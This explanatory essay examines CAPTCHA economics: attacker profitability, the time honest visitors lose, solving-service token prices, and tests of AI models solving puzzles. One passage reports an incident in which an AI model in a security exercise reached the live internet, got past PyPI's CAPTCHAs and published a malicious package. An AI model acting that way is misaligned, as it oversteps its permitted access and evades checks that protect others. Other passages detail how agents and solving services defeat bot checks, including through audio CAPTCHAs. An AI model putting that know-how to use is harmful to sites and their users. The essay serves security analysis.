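The same cost hardly matters to someone breaking into accounts. In a common form of this attack, a program tries usernames and passwords stolen from one site on another. If the login page demands a CAPTCHA every time, the attacker pays for one solve per attempt, and each attempt is worth the value of a hijacked account multiplied by the chance that the password works.

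The security company DeepStrike (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Javelin that estimated account takeover affected 6 million consumers in 2025 and cost them more than $15 billion, or about $2,500 each. At $4 per thousand solves, that amount buys 625,000 solves, so the CAPTCHA would make the attack unprofitable only if fewer than one attempt in 625,000 succeeded. Thieves rarely keep everything their victims lose, but a thief who kept 1% would have $25 per account and could still afford 6,250 attempts for each success.

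Estimates of the losses vary, but no plausible figure changes the result. Federal Reserve Financial Services, which runs payment systems for US banks, cites an industry study that put them at $15.6 billion in 2024, up from $12.7 billion the year before. The FBI's count for 2025 is much smaller, at $262 million across about 5,100 complaints, according to LastPass, a password manager company. That averages about $51,000 per complaint, probably because people who lose large sums are the most likely to complain.

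Suppose one in 1,000 attempts by such a thief succeeds and brings in $25. Each attempt is then worth 2.5 cents, so solves would have to cost more than $25 per thousand to deter the thief. The highest list price in July 2026 was $5 per thousand.

Ticket resale looks similar. At $4 per thousand solves, solving a separate CAPTCHA for each of the 379,776 tickets in the FTC's case against Key Investment Group would have added about $1,500 to the broker's costs, or less than half a cent a ticket.

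### A cheap first filter

Sites with something valuable to protect therefore need other defences, such as codes sent by text message, closing suspicious accounts or extra checks. Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is still useful as a step before these defences. They cost the site more than a CAPTCHA and bother honest visitors more, but the site doesn't have to apply them to everybody, as long as it applies them before the attacker starts making a profit.

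In the webmail example, a spammer loses money on the first 100 messages, so the provider can wait until a new account reaches that number before asking for a text message code. Many honest users will never send that many messages in a short time, so they will never see the second check. Without the CAPTCHA, the spammer would profit from the first message onward, and the provider would have to ask everyone for a code at sign-up. The researchers concluded that the best time to introduce the more expensive check is exactly at the break-even point.

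They doubted that site owners had worked out such models, but saw some acting as if they had. Google asked for a text message code only after a visitor had passed the CAPTCHA and crossed some threshold, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts had once sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, but became hard to find at any price after this change.

The argument has two weak points. First, the site has to know roughly where the break-even point is. The value of a spam message is uncertain by a factor of 100 in the researchers' own example, and a site that estimates the break-even point too high lets the attacker profit. Second, the grace period gets shorter as solves get cheaper. At 10 cents per thousand solves, the provider would have to step in after ten messages, which an ordinary new user might send on the first day.

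The other is that a different simple filter might do the same job. Wikimedia's engineers have often discussed turning the CAPTCHA off, and a proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator set out how to test this. The proposer reasoned that anyone who cares about spamming Wikipedia has probably beaten the CAPTCHA already, and that the bots it does stop are simple enough to catch in other ways. If so, software could stop those bots without making honest visitors solve puzzles.

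The earlier floods of spam show that the CAPTCHA was stopping something, but they don't settle this point because they only show what happened with nothing in its place. The proposed test would have come closer to an answer by checking whether other automated tools could manage the extra spam. It required each wiki's community to agree and someone to promise to clean up afterwards.

### What a fall in attacks can show

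hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, said in February that they remain useful because they raise attackers' costs and slow them down. It said attack volume regularly fell by 70–90% on sites that adopted its paid product, even where they already had a firewall meant to block bots.

These are a vendor's figures about its own product. hCaptcha did not give the number of sites or define an attack, and it compared each site only with its own past. That comparison probably overstates the product's effect, because companies tend to buy protection when attacks are at their worst. hCaptcha describes its new customers as sites under regular attack that have tried weaker alternatives. If attacks come in waves, some of the fall would have happened anyway. A before-and-after count can also miss bots that get past the new check and look like the site's real users.

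Even an accurate figure would not show whether the attackers gave up or moved to another site. Suppose a spammer can earn half a cent from each account on either of two forums, and one of them adds a CAPTCHA that costs 0.2 cents to pass. Spamming that forum still makes a profit of 0.3 cents an account, so the CAPTCHA does not meet the condition for deterrence. But a spammer with limited time or equipment will do better on the other forum and may move there entirely. Attacks on the protected forum would then fall by 100% while total spam stayed the same.

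The forum's owner would still be pleased, and a site can reasonably buy a CAPTCHA for this reason alone. The benefit to the web as a whole could be anywhere from nothing to the full 70–90%. Attack counts from similar sites without hCaptcha over the same weeks would help narrow this range. hCaptcha says that millions of websites and apps use its products, so it may be able to make part of this comparison, for instance between sites that adopted the paid version at different times, but individual site owners can't. When a writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring project, added Cloudflare Turnstile to its website, the logs supported only the conclusion that some bots "may have stopped scanning the page".

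Wikimedia ran a more careful test of hCaptcha on the French Wikipedia's sign-up page. From October to December 2025, the page showed hCaptcha to 90% of traffic and the old text CAPTCHA to the rest, according to the *hCaptcha* task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Running both at the same time avoids distortion from attacks that come in waves, but it can't show whether spammers moved to other websites.

Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reported that in the wider trial, which also covered the English and Japanese Wikipedias and a few others, hCaptcha detected and deterred "some" bad-faith automated activity, partly by giving volunteers signals to investigate. Wikimedia decided to extend it to all its wikis. The announcement is better evidence than hCaptcha's post that the product helps, because Wikimedia is a customer with no product to sell. But it gave no percentage, so it is weaker support for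 a figure as high as 70–90%.

### What honest visitors pay

CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) measured how much. It recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and had each of them solve ten CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular websites used. Half knew that the study was about CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing account sign-up forms, and a CAPTCHA appeared each time they pressed "submit". The table gives the range of average solving times across the study's settings and the value of that time at an assumed $20 an hour.

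| Type of CAPTCHA | Average solving time | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox only | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 1.7–2.7 cents |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 5–8.5 cents |
| reCAPTCHA, image puzzle | 15–26 seconds | 8–14 cents |
| hCaptcha, image puzzle | 18–32 seconds | 10–18 cents |
| Arkose Labs, rotating or choosing a picture | 18–42 seconds | 10–23 cents |
| GeeTest, slider | 28–30 seconds | 16–17 cents |

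People who solved CAPTCHAs while filling in sign-up forms took about 27% longer on average than people who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. Most earlier studies had asked people directly to solve CAPTCHAs, so they may have underestimated how long real visitors take. Paid participants may also differ from the public, since the study could only time people willing to finish.

To avoid these problems, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik put reCAPTCHA v2 on a real service for *Dazed & Confused* (2023). For about 13 months, students and staff at the University of California, Irvine encountered it when they created an account with the computing school or reset a password. They did not know about the study until it was over. The researchers analysed 9,141 solves, most of them by 3,625 identifiable people.

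The average solve took 3.53 seconds. Google's records showed that about 80% of sessions needed only the checkbox, so the researchers assumed that the fastest 80% of times were checkbox solves. On that assumption, the checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average, and a check with an image puzzle took 10.3 seconds. These times are probably close to the shortest any site can expect, because most participants were young, used computers heavily and were on the campus network, and the researchers chose Google's "easy" setting.

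At $20 an hour, the 3.53 seconds an average visitor spends on a CAPTCHA are worth about 2 cents. An attacker who buys solves at $2 per thousand pays 0.2 cents, a tenth as much. An image puzzle costs the visitor 5.7 cents, nearly 30 times the attacker's cost. The visitor and the hired worker spend roughly similar amounts of time, but the worker's time is much cheaper. Even at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the average visitor loses about 0.7 cents, three and a half times the price of a solve.

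If a site shows reCAPTCHA to 100,000 honest visitors a month, the few seconds each one spends add up to about 98 hours, worth almost $2,000. A bot's owner pays $200 to pass it 100,000 times. To be worthwhile overall, the CAPTCHA has to prevent at least $2,000 worth of harm each month. The site has little reason to make this calculation, since it suffers from the spam but its visitors lose the time.

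The campus study by Searles and colleagues also estimated that people worldwide had spent at least 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. About 60% of those hours went to the old distorted-text version and the rest to reCAPTCHA v2. The estimate rests on Google's 2010 statement that reCAPTCHA had 100 million users a day, which the researchers treated as 100 million solves a day for every year since, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

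CAPTCHAs take some users longer than others. In the campus study, first-year students took 5.15 seconds on average and final-year students 2.85, largely because first-year students had more of the slow solves that the researchers attributed to image puzzles (38% against 13%). This may be because Google had less browsing history to judge them by, though the study could not test this. In the Mechanical Turk study by Searles and colleagues, solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

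Making the puzzles harder adds to the burden on users and may do little to stop solving services. On hCaptcha's difficult setting, participants in the Mechanical Turk study took longer, and their accuracy fell from 81% to 71%. Jin and colleagues had earlier found that the same setting made little difference to the services' speed or success.

Some visitors give up, and this is the loss that site owners notice. Searles and colleagues measured it in a second Mechanical Turk study, in which 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) left before finishing. People who signed up to create accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as people who signed up to solve CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of those who left did so before solving the first one. Doubling the pay halved the number who left the account-creation version, but more people left the other version.

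This figure does not show what share of customers a shop would lose by adding a CAPTCHA. The participants had to complete ten forms or puzzles for a small payment. Some would have left even without CAPTCHAs, but no group did the task without them for comparison. People will also put up with more for a concert ticket they badly want than for a newsletter they are mildly curious about. The campus study could not measure this loss, because students who needed an account had to solve the CAPTCHA.

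Wikimedia's figures for real sign-ups do not settle the matter either. *Establish baselines for account creation behaviour*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, covers the first three weeks of January 2026, when eight Wikipedias were using hCaptcha. On those eight, 80.0% of people who started the sign-up form did not complete it, against 79.9% on the other wikis. The hCaptcha wikis had a higher rate on phones (73.8% against 68.2%) and a slightly lower one on computers (82.4% against 84.0%). The two groups of wikis serve different languages, the counts include bots, and the analyst could not tell at which step people left.

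### Visitors who cannot pass

CAPTCHAs shut some people out entirely. Wikimedia's old test was an image of distorted English words with no audio version, so visitors who could not see it could not pass. The engineers who described it in 2020 estimated that 20–30% of human attempts failed. They expected people who did not speak English to do worse, and people who could not read or type the Latin alphabet to be shut out as well.

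People who failed the CAPTCHA could ask a volunteer to create an account for them. On the English Wikipedia, they first had to read a long page of instructions. Many smaller wikis had no such procedure, and the Simple English Wikipedia sent people to its general discussion page. In a comment on the task, one engineer rated the problem for visually impaired people a medium priority because it affected few people but excluded them almost completely from editing. Cutting the volunteers' workload from spambots was a high priority.

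Many newer CAPTCHAs offer an audio alternative, which is slow. Searles and colleagues cite an earlier large study in which audio CAPTCHAs took 28.4 seconds on average and distorted text took 9.8 seconds. At $20 an hour, the audio version costs about 16 cents of a person's time and the text version about 5 cents. The study's participants came from Mechanical Turk and a solving service, so these times may not reflect those of blind people.

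An audio version gives attackers a second way in. By 2017 researchers had built software that solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges, in about five seconds each. A site that offers audio for blind visitors therefore lets attackers choose the easier of the two tests.

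## When software solves as well as paid workers

Customers of a solving service have no reason to care whether a person or a program produced the answers. Solver parity means that software matches paid workers on accuracy, speed and price at once. Workers solve image puzzles with about 90% accuracy, in 20–40 seconds each, for $1–4 per thousand.

Software can match paid workers on accuracy, speed and cost at very different times. Programs that cost almost nothing to run now pass Google's image puzzles about as often as workers do, but they take longer. Some commercial AI models judge the pictures more accurately than those programs, but they are even slower and cost far more than a worker.

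### Why custom solvers lost to workers in 2010

Fifteen years ago, solving a CAPTCHA with software required a program built for that particular CAPTCHA. Motoyama and colleagues tested two such tools. The first was Xrumer, a $540 program for spamming forums with several solvers built in. All but one of these solvers read every test image correctly in a second or less on a cheap laptop, which was better than any worker could do.

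The spam program Xrumer matched paid workers only on weak CAPTCHAs. Its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of the main forum packages. Developers then changed those CAPTCHAs, and by 2010 researchers found only one major package that Xrumer could still beat. Xrumer's author had meanwhile connected it to two services that used human workers.

The second program targeted reCAPTCHA's distorted words. It solved 30% of 100 images from early 2008 and 18% of 100 from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. It took 105 seconds per image on a laptop, or 12 seconds with slightly lower accuracy. News of the program appeared in mid-December 2009. By late January reCAPTCHA had changed its images again, and the developer never updated the program.

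Motoyama and colleagues then worked out when a solving service should commission software instead of hiring people. Once built, a program costs almost nothing to run, so the question is how many attempts it takes to recover the development cost:

break-even attempts = development cost ÷ (workers' pay per solve × software's accuracy)

A program that cost $10,000 to develop and solved CAPTCHAs with 30% accuracy would have to make more than 65 million attempts, about 20 million of them successful, before it became cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per thousand. Solving 20 million CAPTCHAs would have taken all the services together nearly three weeks at the industry's estimated capacity. A program that solved only one kind of CAPTCHA would have needed to keep working for much longer.

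Low accuracy also limited how long a program stayed useful. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed attempts, and a site that saw its overall success rate drop over several days could infer that software was solving its CAPTCHAs. Some sites kept a replacement CAPTCHA ready for when this happened. Mr. E, who owned a solving service and had tried automated solving, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

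CAPTCHAs reversed the attacker's usual advantage in security contests, which is that attackers can keep inventing new attacks that the defender must learn to recognise. A site could easily change its puzzle, and the attacker had the harder job of recognising the new one. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that sites had largely won against software, but noted that a technological breakthrough could change that.

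### General models remove the development cost

The breakthrough was the vision-language model, an AI system that takes pictures and text together and replies in text. Because it can follow the same written instruction that a visitor sees, nobody has to build a new program for each puzzle. The development cost in the 2010 formula falls to almost nothing, and the attacker pays for each use instead:

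cost per correct solve = price per attempt ÷ accuracy

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types from a public collection, comparing their answers with stored solutions without contacting any live site. Using only the instructions written for human visitors, the models solved 42.3% on average. Rewriting the instructions for each type of puzzle raised the average to just 43.4%, so work on individual puzzle types, which had cost $10,000 in the 2010 example, made almost no difference.

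Success depended heavily on the type of puzzle. On eleven types, including picking out an animal and matching pictures, the models averaged more than 40%. A twelfth, clicking on a given shape, fell a little short, but the researchers considered it effectively broken. The other six stayed below 20%:

- adding up the numbers on a group of dice
- clicking icons in a given order
- placing a dot at the end of a path
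- choosing the largest region in a drawing
- rotating an object to match another
- selecting every square that contains a particular object

A solver that fails often can still be useful if the site allows several attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 60% of the time has a 94% chance of passing within three tries. GPT-5, the strongest model overall, needed tens of seconds per attempt on the eleven solved types and cost less than 10 cents per success. On the six hard types, each success cost 10 to 100 times as much.

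Wang and colleagues described GPT-5's cost on the easier puzzles as similar to a human's. Their figure for humans was 0.5–2 cents per solve, or $5–20 per thousand, which is several times the $1–4 per thousand that Nguyen and colleagues found. GPT-5 cost 10 cents per solve, or $100 per thousand. On these types of puzzle, it was close to workers in accuracy and speed but far more expensive.

### What the 2026 tests found

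Free software has come closest to matching paid workers. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran openly available image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop, without training them on CAPTCHAs. The software passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%) on demonstration pages and real login pages. Each session used a fresh browser with no Google account or browsing history, so Google always showed a puzzle. Successful sessions took a median of 57 seconds, partly because Google often asked for several puzzles in a row.

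The same researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial AI model from Anthropic, on stored reCAPTCHA puzzles. It solved 95.5% of 200 puzzles made of nine separate photographs, at an average cost of 15 cents per puzzle. On 200 puzzles that cut a single photograph into 16 squares, it solved 50.5% at an average of 27 cents per puzzle.

A month later, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *CaptchaAgent* that their system, running on three models, had success rates of 46–47% on 225 interactive puzzles of 20 types. An existing browser agent running on the same models solved 20–25%. Better software around a model can therefore roughly double its success rate.

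In February, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had found almost the opposite in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. They created 27 new types of puzzle designed to stop AI agents. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and agents running on five other models solved 0.9–3.2%. Some models took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle.

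The cost column in the table shows the amount spent on the model divided by the number of correct answers, except where the source gives the cost directly.

| Source | Solver | Puzzles | Correct | Time | Cost per thousand correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Paid workers | Image puzzles | About 90% | 20–40 seconds | $1–4 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 18 types, stored | 61% | Tens of seconds | Under $100 on solved types |
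| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | Free models on a laptop | reCAPTCHA, live | 92.6% of sessions | 57 seconds (median) | Close to zero |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | Claude Sonnet 5 | reCAPTCHA, nine photographs, stored | 95.5% | 38 seconds | $157 |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | Claude Sonnet 5 | reCAPTCHA, 16 squares, stored | 50.5% | 84 seconds | $531 |
| Sun and colleagues | CaptchaAgent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 types, interactive | 46.8% | Not reported | $154 |
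| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 27 new types, interactive | 3.2% | Not reported | About $390 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 27 new types, interactive | 5.9% | Not reported | About $390,000 |

GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, and its scores on individual types are all multiples of 20%. That fits a test of five puzzles per type, or 135 in total, of which it would have solved eight at about $390 each. Gemini 3 Flash solved a smaller share, but its whole run cost only $6.50, or about 39 cents per success. An attacker who could fail 97% of the time would choose the cheaper model, but few sites would allow so many failures.

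### Why the results disagree

These tests used different puzzles. Software can now easily recognise an object in a photograph, but exact positions, counts and sequences are harder. Results vary even within reCAPTCHA. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free software passed 99.5% of sessions in which Google showed only sets of separate photographs, but 86–88% of those in which at least half the puzzles were single photographs cut into squares.

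A solver's success rate can also be higher or lower in live sessions than on stored puzzles. On stored puzzles, the free software got only 58% of the first kind and 43.5% of the second exactly right. Its success rate in live sessions was much higher because Google let it try again with new puzzles and seemed to accept some answers that were slightly wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than the free software on stored puzzles, but it often ran out of time when a live session required several puzzles, because a live reCAPTCHA challenge expires after about two minutes without an answer. Every live failure the researchers saw was a timeout, and the trial was too small for them to give a success rate.

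The same time limit explains the best-known recent failure. Anthropic (2026) assessed four security exercises in which its models had reached the real internet by mistake. In one, Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. It first needed an account, and PyPI's sign-up page had bot protection.

Press reports focused on the model's struggle with the CAPTCHAs. Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that the CAPTCHAs had stumped it. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted an account in which the model went back and forth over an odd-shape-out puzzle until the challenge expired. But according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the model had read a distorted-text CAPTCHA without trouble and had learned to answer the image puzzles.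 The site rejected its answers to those puzzles because it reasoned for more than two minutes each time, and it got through once it worked faster.

Anthropic confirms that the model registered an account and published the package, which 15 outside computers installed. The company believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. Besides the CAPTCHAs, the model spent hundreds of steps searching for an email provider that PyPI would accept and a phone number to register with. It was accurate enough to pass a CAPTCHA but still too slow, and a paid worker would have finished sooner. The episode doesn't show that CAPTCHAs reliably stop such models, since this one did register.

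Test results also go out of date quickly. Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, but their main results come from models released in the first half of 2025. Their paper reproduces earlier scores for the browser agent on the same puzzles. The agent solved 5.7% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40% with o3, which OpenAI released about a year later. A success rate of 46–47% with older models is therefore a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.

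Evidence about those is thinner. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), Schneier compared the Claude story with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly strange CAPTCHAs, and found it hard to know what to believe. The accounts could both be true, since they concern different models and different puzzles, and the game may not have the time limit that made Claude fail.

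### The price race

On the puzzles that general models can solve, price is the largest remaining gap. At 10 cents a solve, GPT-5 cost 50 times as much as a worker at $2 per thousand. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. If CAPTCHAs follow that trend and workers' prices stay the same:

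years to equal prices = ln(AI price ÷ worker price) ÷ ln(13) = ln(50) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 1.5

The price gap would close in about 18 months. The newest models that Wang and colleagues tested date from November 2025, so the two prices would meet around May 2027. Each doubling of the starting gap would add only a little over three months.

| Worker price per thousand | AI price relative to worker price | Time to equal prices |
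|---|---|---|
| $4 | 25 times | 15 months |
| $2 | 50 times | 18 months |
| $1 | 100 times | 22 months |

The assumed rate of decline is much weaker. Epoch AI's figure is an average, and individual tasks can differ from it greatly. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with 47-fold at the average rate. Costs on other tasks must have fallen more slowly than average, and CAPTCHAs could be among them.

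The figure also describes a fixed target, a science test whose questions stay the same while newer and smaller models catch up. A site, however, can switch to puzzles that only the latest and most expensive models can solve. The price of an AI solve then jumps back up, as it did for GPT-5 on the six hard types.

A third problem is that an agent does more than look at a picture. It has to read the page, act, check the result and often repeat the process, and each step adds to the cost of using the model. This is why Sivakorn and Gottlieb's Claude costs were high. If the price of a solve had fallen from 10 cents at Epoch AI's rate, it would have been about 1.2 cents by September 2026. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's cheapest result was nearly 16 cents per correct answer. The two tests used different puzzles and methods, so this neither refutes nor supports the trend.

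Running a browser and hiding its location also cost money, and those costs may not fall as AI gets cheaper. They matter more when human workers charge less, and $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs is only a fifth of a cent each.

For common puzzles, however, software has already beaten paid workers. The all-software service that Jin and colleagues priced in 2023 charged less than a rival that used people, and by July 2026 the lowest list price for any type of CAPTCHA was $0.10 per thousand solves.

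The laptop experiment suggests how such prices are possible. Including time lost on failed sessions, Sivakorn and Gottlieb's software needed about 104 seconds per pass, or 29 hours for a thousand passes run one at a time. If workers charge $2 per thousand, the software would be cheaper as long as the computer cost less than 7 cents an hour to run. Most of that time is spent waiting for pages and clicking, and the models take only a second or so per puzzle, so one computer could probably run several sessions at once.

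The price of a general model therefore matters mainly for new or unusual puzzles that no specialised program can yet solve.

### Can new puzzles stay ahead?

CAPTCHA designers can reply that sites have always won by changing the puzzle, and some recent evidence supports them. GPT-5 solved more than 95% of puzzles that asked it to choose the pictures containing a certain animal. When Wang and colleagues changed the task to clicking within 15 pixels of every visible eye of the animal, the GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0%, and the best of the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 23.3%. Liu and colleagues went further by designing 27 types of puzzle, 25 of which a program can generate in practically unlimited supply.

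The way the researchers chose their puzzles partly explains that second result. They first tried each candidate on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of a small sample and people solved more than 90%, so Gemini 3 Flash was likely to score low in the final test. But the five other models, which weren't used in the selection, scored about as badly, so the puzzles exploited weaknesses that models of late 2025 shared. The result gives little indication of how long those weaknesses will last.

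Other puzzles have not stayed hard for long. Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, which require the visitor to swap two pictures to complete a line, and 100% of the animal puzzles. In *COGNITION*, GPT-5 at first solved none of the rotation puzzles, one of the six hard types. It solved half after seeing two worked examples, and the researchers reclassified the type as nearly broken.

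Changing the pictures while keeping the task gives even less protection. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. A fast specialised model handles familiar pictures, while a slower general model handles the rest, and its answers train the specialised one. After about two puzzles' worth of taxi pictures, a category new to it, the specialised model recognised 96% of taxis. It recognised only 48% of boats, because boats vary more and there were few examples.

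The researchers also simulated a CAPTCHA provider that altered its pictures to confuse the specialised model. The model's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, but the general model still got 75% right, and retraining the specialised model on the general model's answers brought it back to 65%. In a simulated year of monthly alterations, the solver recovered every time. The test was limited because it marked single pictures instead of complete puzzles, and the simulated provider never changed the task itself, which is the more effective defence.

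Even so, cheaper adaptation changes the 2010 calculation. If adapting a solver to a new set of pictures cost $10 instead of $10,000, the solver would recover that cost after 20,000 successful solves instead of 20 million, compared with workers paid $0.50 per thousand. At their slowest measured rate in 2010, Antigate's workers would have needed 12 minutes to produce 20,000 solves. A provider can't force an attacker to spend another $10 every 12 minutes unless it can automatically generate tasks new enough that the solver must be adapted again.

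Each new task also has to remain easy for people. People spent 31 seconds on an average puzzle from Liu and colleagues, longer than on most of the reCAPTCHA image puzzles that Searles and colleagues timed. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about 17 cents. Wang and colleagues argued that clicking on eyes would feel natural to people, but precise clicking is difficult for someone with a tremor or a small screen. Sun and colleagues warned that crowded pictures and precise movements can add to the burden on legitimate users.

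Software can also get past a site's checks by solving the audio CAPTCHA offered to blind visitors. According to *AI agents coordinate hacking*, in the security newsletter TechLetters, an AI agent recently passed one on a live site to register a web address.

A new puzzle can therefore keep software out, probably for months, if it changes the task and the provider replaces it regularly. But 31 seconds is within the time paid workers already spend on image puzzles, so solving services would probably offer the new one for about their usual $1–4 per thousand once there was enough demand, as DeCaptcher did with Asirra within six weeks. For a site whose CAPTCHA now costs $0.10 per thousand to pass, the higher price would help against low-value spam but not against account thieves, who can afford either price.

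## Why a passed test can be sold to someone else

An attacker whose software can't solve a new puzzle can still pay a person to solve it, because one party can earn the proof of passing and another can use it. Text message codes and established accounts are transferable too.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. A test shows that somebody passed it. It doesn't show who that person was or who will use the result.
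2. The result takes a portable form. After the test, the site deals with a token, a code or a logged-in account, and no longer with the person who earned it.
3. Whoever holds the result can pass it on, and the site usually can't tell.
4. Among all the people able to pass, some will do it for others at a low price.

If all four hold, the check costs an attacker no more than the cheapest willing supplier charges, however hard the test is. Software may be cheaper still, so this is an upper limit. The supplier's own price has three parts:

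supplier's price = time taken × hourly pay + cost of handing over the result + compensation for risk

In 2023, customers paid up to about 24 cents per hour for people to solve image puzzles. At that rate, a 30-second puzzle costs 0.2 cents, or $2 per thousand. The price covers little besides the worker's time, because handing over the result costs almost nothing and the worker runs little risk. If the site made the puzzle take a minute, the attacker would pay another 0.2 cents, while an honest visitor would lose another 30 seconds, worth about 17 cents at $20 an hour.

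Attackers can buy passed tests most easily when one person can pass many times. A worker can solve thousands of text CAPTCHAs in a day, so a small workforce can serve many attackers. Buying is harder when each person can supply a proof only once, because an attacker who needs 10,000 proofs has to find 10,000 people and offer enough to persuade the most reluctant of them.

### Five cases

A remote worker at a solving service fits the argument exactly, since the service simply forwards the worker's token to the bot.

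A rented phone number works similarly. The site sends a code to check that the applicant controls a phone. The vendor owns the phone and sells the code to the applicant. The site has confirmed that somebody controls the number, but that person is not the one opening the account.

The owner of a borrowed account may have passed every check honestly years before giving someone else the password. No proof is fake, so the site can detect only a change in behaviour. The owner risks more than a CAPTCHA worker because the site may close the account, which may also carry the owner's name. Owners are therefore likely to charge more.

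A blind visitor may ask a friend to solve an image puzzle. Technically, this is the same as buying a solved CAPTCHA, since one person passes the test and another uses the result. Many people need this help because they cannot pass alone. In the user study for *ThermoCAPTCHA*, participants with impaired vision who were not wearing glasses succeeded in 48% of their reCAPTCHA attempts, compared with 82.5% for participants with normal vision.

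In the last case, a person logs in and then lets an AI agent continue in the same browser. The site detects the usual account, device and connection, and nothing has left the person's computer, but software is now using trust that the person earned.

A site that managed to block every transfer would shut out the blind visitor's friend along with the hired worker.

### What solving services delivered in July 2026

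Ousat and colleagues tested how well bought tokens work against current checks. They built their own login pages and kept them online for more than eight months so that the CAPTCHA providers would not be judging brand-new sites. They then ordered tokens from seven solving services, running 100 trials for each pairing of a service and a check it claimed to support. They confirmed each result by sending the token to the CAPTCHA provider's verification server.

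| Check | Services offering it | Tokens accepted | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 | 100% | 53 seconds |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 6 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy setting | 2 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard setting | 2 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 | 0–63%, average 23% | 18 seconds |

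For reCAPTCHA v3, the researchers counted a token as a success only if its score was above Google's suggested threshold of 0.5. Three of the seven services produced none. The researchers' explanation is that v3 scores the session that produced the token, and a session on a service's own systems has little of the history that Google looks for. Turnstile has no puzzle either, yet all six services that offered it passed every time, so removing the puzzle is not enough to stop a solving service.

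A low success rate raises the price of each usable token. If a customer pays $2 per thousand tokens and 23% of them work, a thousand usable tokens cost $8.70. At 63%, the best service's success rate, they would cost $3.17. The account thief who could afford $25 per thousand would profit at either price.

The study also found that when a score-based check relies on the trust an established account has built up, an attacker can supply such an account and reuse its trust, paying once instead of for each pass.

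Google keeps its scoring secret and can change it at any time, so the v3 figures may not hold for long or on every site. The result for reCAPTCHA v2 is firmer because all seven services had a perfect record. Ousat and colleagues advise sites to treat a token from a completed challenge as weak evidence that the visitor is human.

### What a phone-verified account costs

Many platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, on the theory that phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than solved CAPTCHAs. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. Researchers at Cambridge track the prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper in *Science* that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

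The average prices below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and cover the year to July 2025. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic and used four at a time to calculate the index. The last column compares these prices with the price of one solved CAPTCHA, at $2 per thousand.

| Country or platform | Average price per verification | Multiple of the price of a CAPTCHA |
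|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 2,465 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 1,620 |
| United States | $0.26 | 130 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 50 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 40 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | 510 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | 445 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 | 60 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 | 55 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | 50 |
| Meta, Grindr and Shopify, worldwide | $0.08 | 40 |

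Even the cheapest verification is a much bigger obstacle than a CAPTCHA for someone who earns very little per action. The email spammer who makes $0.00001 a message would have to send 10,000 messages to recover the cost of a 10-cent verification, compared with 100 messages for a CAPTCHA at $1 per thousand. Verification is still a minor expense for a ticket broker. At the average US price, verifying an account that can buy six tickets adds about 4 cents to the cost of each ticket.

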